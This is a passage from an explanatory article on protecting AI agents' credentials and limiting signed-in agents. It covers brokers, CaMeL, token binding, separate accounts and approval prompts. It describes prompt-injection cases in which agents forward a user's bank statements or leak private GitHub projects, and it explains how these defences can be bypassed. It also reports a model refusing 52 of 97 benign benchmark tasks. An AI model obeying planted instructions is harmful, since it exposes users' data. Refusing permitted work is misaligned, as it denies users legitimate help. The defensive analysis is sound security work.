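The failure also weakens the FRED half of the experiment. The researchers explain that a successful call is necessary for comparison, because a sandbox that never sends a key anywhere would also pass the leak tests. They had such a call for GitHub but not for FRED, so the GitHub half is better evidence that the vault sends a key to the right place and withholds it elsewhere.

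All five researchers who wrote the paper list Corvic addresses, so they were testing their employer's product. They chose the 16 probes themselves and write that the sample is too small to estimate how often the vault would fail. They did not test redirects, in which a service answers a request by sending it on to another address, perhaps with the key still attached. They also did not test what happens if an attacker takes over the registered service.

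They also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The score for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, for indirect prompt injection from 25 to 12, and for a connection with excessive permissions from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgments. Neither experiment included a prompt injection, so no measurement supports the drop from 25 to 12.

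### The five stages of exposure

Kenney and colleagues divide the exposure of a credential into five stages, which make it easier to see what a broker can remove:

| Stage | What happens | With a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Someone puts a secret into a prompt, a file or a tool's settings | Removed, if people stop doing it |
| Propagation | Histories, logs, memory and generated code acquire copies | Removed for secrets that never entered |
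| Trigger | Planted text or a model's error leads to disclosure or misuse | Remains |
| Execution | The service carries out what the credential permits | Remains |
| Persistence | A copied credential keeps working elsewhere | Reduced, because the agent has no copy to leak |

Removing the first two stages helps considerably. Careless debugging output caused most of the negligent leaks that Chen and colleagues found in agent skills, and a skill that used a broker would have no key to print. But developers would have to rewrite any skill that expects to read the key itself, and the same sequence begins again if a user pastes a password into the chat.

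For website logins, the removal is also less complete than it appears in the table, because the agent still gets the signed-in session even though the password stays out of the model.

The last stage remains a problem because a broker usually stores the same kind of secret the agent would have held. Ganesan points out that keys in vaults are still bearer tokens, so a thief who steals one can use it anywhere. Kenney and colleagues report that in June 2024 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected unauthorized access to secrets stored for its users' hosted applications, and advised those users to replace their credentials. The Drift customers had a similar problem with Salesloft.

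Ganesan proposes replacing shared secrets with keys that never leave a computer's secure hardware, and with short-lived tokens that work only for the holder of such a key. Copied tokens would then be useless, but he has not yet fully implemented the design.

### Forwarding mail without the password

The main objection to brokers is that an agent can misuse an account without seeing its password. In the earlier example of the user who wants her electricity bill, she has approved the login, 1Password has filled in the password and code, and Claude is searching her mailbox.

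One of the messages it opens is from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward her bank statements to an outside address. If the model follows the instruction, the agent searches for the statements and forwards them. The mail service accepts the request because it comes from a properly signed-in session.

Every protection in the broker has worked. The login page was genuine, the user approved the login herself, and the model still doesn't have her password. But the attacker has her bank statements, and changing the password that evening would not get them back.

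1Password acknowledges that its guarantees cover only the storage, approval, delivery and filling of credentials, and says that the agent's maker is responsible for safeguards after the login. Digital Trends' *1Password lets Claude inside your accounts without handing over the keys* also says that a secure login protects the credentials but does not settle whether the agent can be trusted.

The agent can also find new secrets in the mailbox, such as the login code that Comet's agent read in Brave's demonstration. The broker hides the secrets it stores, but it cannot hide those that other services send by email.

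A case from 2025 shows the same gap with a program's token. Ganesan describes how someone posted a malicious issue, a kind of problem report, in a public GitHub project. An agent read the issue and then copied material from the user's private projects into a public proposal. The agent's token covered every project the user could reach. A vault like Corvic's would probably not have prevented this, because the agent sent its requests to GitHub, the registered address, and the attacker never needed the token.

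Brokers are still useful despite this objection, because an attacker who only steers the agent loses his access when the agent stops. If he had the mail password, he could keep trying to log in from his own computer. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a broker of this kind for AI agents in healthcare. An attacker who takes over one of these agents can send requests through the broker but can't take the keys. The broker also limits the number, size and destination of his requests.

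### Changing and withdrawing keys

Brokers make rotation easier because they reduce the number of places where a key is stored. Suppose a company has copied a key into 12 configuration files, and whoever replaces it has a 5 per cent chance of overlooking each one. The chance of missing at least one is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46 per cent.

An overlooked file either stops a program from working or gives staff a reason to keep the old key active. With one copy of the key in a vault, the chance of a mistake is 5 per cent. The agent's instructions don't have to change because they contain only the name of the connection.

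Ramnath (2026), in *Remove standing access before AI agents exploit it*, writes that companies often set up an agent's keys once and never replace them, because replacing them by hand is inconvenient. He is promoting another 1Password product, which issues credentials to a program for one job and ends its vault access when the job is done. A stolen copy would then be useful for less time, provided the service also stops accepting the credential. Like any rotation, this would not stop a hijacked agent during its job.

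Keeping keys in a vault makes revocation more precise, because an administrator can disable one agent's connection there without replacing a key that other programs use. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) gives the agent only a handle, a temporary reference that works in one session and that the broker can cancel immediately. If someone has copied the key itself, though, the administrator still has to revoke it at the service that issued it.

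A broker that handles only the login has less control afterwards. The website's session can remain open after 1Password discards a login. A user who suspects that Claude has followed planted instructions should stop the agent first and then end the session at the website, because an agent that is still running could presumably log in again with the approval she already gave.

None of this changes what a credential permits. The service sets a token's scope when it issues the token, and storing the token in a vault leaves that scope as it was. Let S be the operations that the service allows with the token, and B the operations that the broker lets through. The agent can carry out

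S ∩ B,

the operations on both lists. If the broker checks only the address, B includes everything the service offers there, so S ∩ B = S. This is why Kenney and colleagues gave excessive permissions the smallest proportional improvement among the threats that started with a score of 20 or more.

The owner can make S smaller by asking the service for a narrower token, or make B smaller by having the broker inspect each request. Jin and colleagues do the latter, with a broker that also checks the type of request, the exact path and the form of the content before it adds the key. In the mail example, a read-only token or a broker that blocks sending would have stopped the agent from forwarding the statements.

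## Limiting what a signed-in agent can do

When a user gives an agent access to a mailbox and the agent forwards bank statements from it, the login is valid, so a defence has to examine the forwarding. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether the request is allowed. They argue that systems should authorize each tool call, instead of authorizing the agent once, when it receives a broad credential.

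Developers, services and users can each limit what a signed-in agent can do. Developers can lock the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, and a service can issue it a token with narrower permissions. Users can keep the agent out of their accounts, or use a device it doesn't control to approve individual actions. Each of these limits makes the agent less useful in some way.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

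Google DeepMind's CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), introduced in 2025, uses two language models. A planning model sees only the user's request, and a reading model handles messages, pages and files but has no tools. Willison proposed this split in 2023, and *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a weakness that CaMeL's developers found in the 2023 proposal.

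Suppose a user asks her agent to send Bob the document he requested, and says that his last message gives the document's name and his address. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The planning model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches Bob's last message, extracts a document name and an email address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software outside both models, runs the program. It fetches the message without showing it to the planning model.
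3. The reading model extracts the name and the address. The interpreter stores them and labels both as derived from the message.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the step against a policy.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. A policy for sending document d to address a could therefore be:

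send only if a ∈ Readers(d),

where Readers(d) is the set of addresses allowed to receive the document. If Bob's address isn't in the set, the interpreter can refuse or ask the user.

If an attacker has planted text in the message telling the agent to forward her bank statements as well, the agent won't forward them, even if neither model detects the attack. The program has no step for forwarding them, and the model that writes programs never receives the message, so the planted text can't make it add one.

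The text might instead get the reading model to return the attacker's address in place of Bob's. The program would then run as planned and try to send the document to the attacker. Willison's earlier design had this weakness, and in CaMeL only the policy stops the document from being sent. The policy does not stop the agent from sending Bob the wrong document if the text makes the reading model pick a different one that he is allowed to read.

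CaMeL would have stopped Brave's attack on Comet early, because a plan for summarizing a Reddit thread has no step that opens Gmail. The same goes for the consent page in Hossen's experiment, where the user wanted only a summary. Hossen's webhook setting is harder for CaMeL to protect, because the user asked the agent to complete the setup tasks in a guide, and the planning model can't list those tasks without reading the guide.

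### Tasks lost and attacks stopped

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel accounts. Combining these tasks with planted instructions gives 949 attack cases. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67 per cent for the original system.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, provide figures for newer models. They divided each simulated account's tools among two to four specialised agents with a coordinating agent above them, then ran the tasks with and without CaMeL in every agent:

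| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Claude Fable 5 completed relatively few tasks because it refused 52 of the 97 even without an attack, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with prompt injection. On the 45 tasks it didn't refuse, its completion rate fell from 91.1 to 84.4 per cent.

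The share of tasks that models can no longer complete under CaMeL has clearly fallen as they have got better at planning. GPT-4.1 lost about half of the tasks it could otherwise do, while GPT-5.5 went from 84 completed tasks to 71. Most of the remaining failures occur because the program has to cover every possible result in advance. An ordinary agent can take an extra step when it finds an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches already in its program.

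It's less clear that GPT-5.5 needed the protection, since none of the 949 attacks worked without it. On these figures, a company using GPT-5.5 would lose 13 of 97 tasks and gain no measurable protection. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and well known, and real attackers can adapt theirs. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a Gray Swan test of 272,000 attacks, in which all 13 frontier models complied at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. CaMeL's advantage is that its protection of the plan does not depend on how persuasive the planted text is.

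Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL with its policies switched off, so the table shows the effect of separating the plan from the content. It does not measure how well the policies catch a swapped address or how many more legitimate tasks they would block.

Two papers presenting rival systems report greater drawbacks to CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's published code and found that no attack succeeded in 629 cases, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. The adaptation and the choice of model may account for some of this shortfall. CaMeL can also be slow. According to *ToolFence* (2026), a single task may require it to write a program, rewrite it after errors and call the reading model repeatedly. Tallam and Miller estimate, based on the speed of GPT-4, that reviewing ten emails could take more than ten seconds.

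### Where CaMeL's protection ends

Several agents can each run CaMeL correctly and still be unsafe together. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a user's request to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. One agent read the database, and the coordinating agent pasted the resulting summary into its instructions to a third agent, which handled messaging. The third agent's planning model treated everything in those instructions as coming from its user, so the agent also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

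Their remedy is to pass outside data between agents through a separate channel that the planning model can't read. This stopped every attack in the benchmark, but GPT-5.5's completion rate dropped further, to 66.0 per cent.

CaMeL also fits agents that call well-defined tools better than agents that operate a screen. A policy can check a call such as "send this document to this address", whereas a click at a certain point on the screen might do anything. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to screen-operating agents. The planning model has to write the whole plan without seeing the screen, including what to do if a cookie notice appears or a click fails. The plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 in AgentDojo, and about half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran.

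The adapted agents retained up to 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks. An attacker still couldn't add steps to the plan but could influence which of its branches the agent took, for example with an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice. Comet works by clicking and typing in web pages, so these results are a better guide than the AgentDojo figures to how much CaMeL would reduce an agent's performance in a browser.

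The labels can also be wrong. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, an address extracted from an untrusted email stays marked as untrusted wherever the program uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that the same researchers found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect influence. For example, a program might send a report to the director if a message marks it urgent and to the finance team otherwise. If the message doesn't mark it urgent, the interpreter may label the choice of the finance team as trusted, even though the message determined it.

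Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL applies its policies one step at a time, while the program is running. A company might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan lacks the approval step, CaMeL detects this only when it reaches the disconnection, after the earlier steps have run. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before it runs and reports to the planning model which path breaks the rule. Because it simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

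Finally, CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted and doesn't check what the agent tells the user. Tallam and Miller warn that the user may paste in text an attacker wrote, or that a summary may relay the attacker's request. Hossen's blocked agents relayed such a request when they recommended the attacker's access review as a next step.

### Related designs in products

No large vendor appears to have put CaMeL itself into a widely used product, but some have done so with related designs. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, now includes a system called FIDES. It labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and the labels follow the content through tool calls. Foerster and colleagues explain that FIDES asks the planning model for one action at a time and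 hides the tools' results from it, so the agent doesn't have to commit to a complete program at the start.

Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise platform has adopted a different approach, checking each proposed tool call against the user's intent and rules written in plain language, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. Such rules are much easier to write than policies in code, but if a language model interprets them, a persuasive enough text might mislead that model too.

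### Narrower tokens

Whoever issues the agent's token can restrict it without knowing anything about the agent's plan. The effect depends on whether a thief has copied the token or a hijacked agent is using it:

| Restriction on a mail token | A thief copies the token | A hijacked agent tries to forward bank statements |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | He can read mail but not send it | The mail service refuses, though the agent may leak the text through another tool |
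| Sending only to the user's accountant | He can write to the accountant | The mail service refuses any other recipient |
| Expiry after one hour | He loses access within the hour | Little effect, because forwarding takes seconds |
| Binding to a key | He can't use it without the key | No effect |

Restricting the recipient would help most in this case, but ordinary OAuth scopes rarely allow it. Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension to OAuth, lets a program request permission as specific as one payment of a stated amount to a named merchant. This works only if the service supports the extension and somebody knows the details before the agent starts work.

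Binding a token to a key addresses theft. In the standard method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the agent's software generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The service records a fingerprint of the public key in the access token. With every request, the software then sends a fresh signature that covers the type of request, the web address, the time and the token itself. The service accepts the request only if

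fingerprint(key that signed the request) = fingerprint in the token.

A thief who copies the token from a log can't produce the signature. He also can't reuse an old signature for long, because each one covers the time and a number that the service can refuse to accept twice.

A hijacked agent passes this check because its software still holds the private key and signs the request to forward the statements just as it signed the request to read them. The signature also doesn't cover the body of the request, where the recipient's address would normally be. Extending it to the body would stop someone from altering the message in transit, but the agent's software would still sign a request containing the attacker's address.

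Binding tokens to private keys would have helped the Drift customers only if Salesloft had kept the keys somewhere the intruders couldn't copy them, since an attacker who finds a key in the same folder as its token can take both.

### The Agent Authenticator

In November 2026, Ganesan proposed the Agent Authenticator, a separate program with a different hardware-held key for each service. The agent can request a signature but never holds the key.

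With a passkey, the browser determines which site a signature is for. Ganesan assigns this job to the software that runs the agent, and that software takes the site's name from the live connection. Planted text can send the agent to a fake site, but the agent has no key for that site.

The user sets the limits in a mandate, a statement she signs with her own passkey. It lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need a fresh approval, and an expiry date. If the agent passes work to another agent, the second mandate has to be a subset of the first:

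M(second agent) ⊆ M(first agent).

A user who wants an agent to find her electricity bill could sign a mandate that lets it read her mail until the evening but requires her approval to send anything. If a planted instruction made the agent try to forward her statements, her phone would show her that message, and her approval would be valid only for it. With the key alone, the agent could have forwarded them without her approval. How well the mandate protects her depends on the limits she sets in it.

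Ganesan judged that the design would have blocked three of five real incidents and contained the other two. One of the three was a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. With hardware keys, there would have been no credentials on disk to collect. One of the two he considers contained is the GitHub attack in which an agent copied private projects into a public one. The design would contain that attack if the mandate named only the project at hand, but a developer who works on ten projects may well list all ten.

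These claims rest on judgment rather than measurement. Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop systems can't reliably prove which program requested a signature, and that a hijacked agent can still misuse whatever its mandate permits. The design also needs services to accept the new signatures. For those that don't, it falls back on a broker that holds ordinary tokens.

### Browsing signed out

An agent can't misuse a session it has no access to. OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025 with an optional logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's existing cookies. This mode works just as well for tasks that don't need an account, such as comparing vacuum cleaners or looking up opening hours.

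In signed-out mode, Comet's agent would have followed the instructions in the Reddit comment only as far as Gmail's login page. It could not have read the login code Perplexity emailed to the user or posted a reply in her name. A planted instruction could still have caused the agent to corrupt the summary or send the attacker anything the user had typed in her request.

The separation has to cover the whole browser. An agent without cookies that shares a browser with an unlocked 1Password extension could sign itself back in, as Comet's agent did in Zenity Labs' demonstration. Signed-out browsing also doesn't help with tasks that require an account, which are the reason people give agents credentials.

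### A separate account for the agent

A user who wants help with her mail can give the agent its own mailbox and forward only the messages it should handle. She can also share one calendar with it and keep the rest private. If a forwarded message contains planted instructions, the agent can expose only what is in its own account. It can't search her old mail for bank statements, and it doesn't receive the login codes and reset links sent to her unless she forwards everything automatically.

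A separate account also lets the service distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. Ganesan counts services' inability to do this among the main failures of current practice. The agent's actions appear under its own name in the logs, and the user can suspend its account without locking herself out. Some business products already register each agent in the company's directory, along with the employee responsible for it.

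Strangers can still write to the agent's mailbox, so it should accept mail only from its owner. Setting all this up takes effort, and many consumer services offer no way to share part of an account. A user who gets tired of forwarding messages one at a time may share the whole mailbox, which removes most of the benefit.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta published a simple rule in October 2025 for deciding how much separation an agent needs. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of three properties:

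- A: it processes input that an attacker may have written
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside

If a, b and c are 1 when the agent has the property and 0 when it doesn't, the rule is

a + b + c ≤ 2.

If a task needs all three, Meta recommends human approval or some other reliable check.

Surapani and colleagues note that an inbox is both something an agent needs permission to read and a source of hostile text. An agent that opens one therefore has properties A and B, and may not send messages, submit forms or open web addresses on its own. The last restriction is easy to forget, but the agent in Zenity Labs' demonstration leaked a password just by loading a page.

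The separation measures would have different effects on an agent that reads both web pages and mail:

| Design | Planted text on a web page | Planted text in an email | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-out browsing | Can't reach her mail or accounts | The agent has no mail to read | Every task behind a login |
| Separate account | Reaches only what she has shared | Reaches only what she has forwarded | Time spent on sharing and forwarding |
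| Rule of Two, with separate sessions for web and mail | The web session has no private data | The mail session can't send anything out | Automatic replies and bookings |

The third row holds only if the sessions really are separate. If the web session writes a summary and the mail session treats it as an instruction, the attacker's text has passed from one session to the other, as it did between Peters-Gill and colleagues' agents. Notes that an agent keeps from one session to the next can also carry the attacker's text.

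The rule is also rough. Willison objected that an agent with only A and C can do harm without any private data. For example, it could delete public pages because of an instruction in a comment. The rule also doesn't distinguish between reading one invoice and reading a whole mailbox.

Still, the rule would have flagged Meta's own support assistant, which took requests from strangers, worked on private accounts and could change them. The rule permits all three with a reliable check, but the assistant's check on the email address didn't work.

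### One code for one payment

The user has to approve some actions herself. European banks have used a method for this, called dynamic linking, since 2019, when detailed rules under the EU's second Payment Services Directive took effect. When a customer makes an online payment, the bank must show her the amount and the payee, and the code that authorizes the payment must be specific to both, so that it becomes invalid if either changes.

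Where an authenticator's login code depends only on a secret K and the time, a simple payment code could depend on the transaction:

payment code = f(K, amount, payee, one-time number).

If a customer approves a payment of €84.20 to her electricity company and a hijacked agent changes the payee to the attacker's account, the bank calculates a different code and the payment fails. A code that approves a whole session is not tied to a payee or amount, so after she enters it, the agent can make any payment the session allows.

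An agent could also request the fraudulent payment from the start, so that the code matches. The customer then has to notice the wrong name on a device that the agent doesn't operate.

The rules allow exceptions for convenience. A bank may skip the code for remote payments of up to €30, until the total passes €100 or the customer has made five such payments in a row. It may also skip the code for payments to anyone the customer has put on a trusted list. A hijacked agent could use the small-payment exception, though the limits keep the loss low. It couldn't add the attacker to the trusted list without another authentication.

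Payments suit this method because two short facts describe almost everything that matters. Approving access to an account takes at least three (the program, the account and the scope), and Hossen's authority envelope gate compared only two. Email is harder still, because a user can check the recipient on her phone but can't easily tell whether the agent has added something to a 40-page attachment.

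### What browser agents and the Model Context Protocol require

Browser agents require the user's approval or attention at certain points. In documents from 2025, Google described prompts that appear in Chrome before its agent completes a purchase, sends a message or signs in with a stored password. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data, and OpenAI's Atlas agent paused on sensitive sites such as banks unless the user was watching.

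These prompts would interrupt several of the attacks in earlier sections, but they are weaker than a payment code. The browser displays them, so the mail service or shop receives no proof that anyone approved the action. If the browser does not recognise an action as sensitive, the service accepts the request. Where a language model classifies actions as sensitive or not, planted text may influence the result.

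The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, has authorization rules based on OAuth. In the November 2025 version, authorization is optional, but a program that uses it must state which server a token is for, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other. A server also may not pass a token it receives on to another service. This prevents one kind of confused deputy problem, in which a server uses a token at a service the token was not issued for. The protocol recommends short-lived tokens and lets a server ask for more scopes (permissions) when the agent needs them, so the agent can start with few.

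None of these rules ties a token to a single action. The protocol recommends that a person be able to refuse tool calls, but it leaves this to the software that runs the agent. Ganesan notes that the tokens are bearer tokens by default and that the rules don't specify where a program should keep its keys. An optional extension supports binding tokens with DPoP.

### Habitual approval

Approval requests protect the user only if she reads them. Suppose her agent makes 40 requests a day, with one malicious request every 50 days. Only one request in 2,000 is then malicious, so a user who approves everything without looking is right 99.95 per cent of the time. If the agent made only two requests a day, one in 100 would be malicious, and she would have more time to check each one. Experience is not reliable protection either. Willison recalls that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing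 attack while jet-lagged.

Frequent approvals also remove much of the benefit of using an agent. If an agent drafts 60 replies, a user who spends 15 seconds checking each will need 15 minutes, which may still be worthwhile. But an agent left working overnight will stop at its first approval request and wait until morning.

Tallam and Miller propose stricter checks for riskier actions. An agent could read ordinary internal data after a basic check. Moving a file within the user's own account would need a quick confirmation if outside content had influenced the request, and sending mail or money would require approval with a second factor. The proposal is sensible, but they haven't tested it with CaMeL, and a user whose agent mostly answers mail would still have to approve every reply.

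Labels like those in CaMeL and FIDES could reduce the number of approvals further, because they mark which values came from outside. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* reports that the company's earlier research showed such tracking can reduce the need for human intervention. If a policy lets the agent answer known contacts without private attachments, the user with 60 replies might have to approve only the four that go to a new address or include a file, and she would have a good reason to read them.

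But someone has to write that policy, and Willison is uneasy about any design that expects ordinary users to think about access rules. He has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully mastered Amazon's. Most users will keep the default policy, as they did with 1Password's eight-hour unlock, so the vendor will largely determine how much the agent can do without asking.
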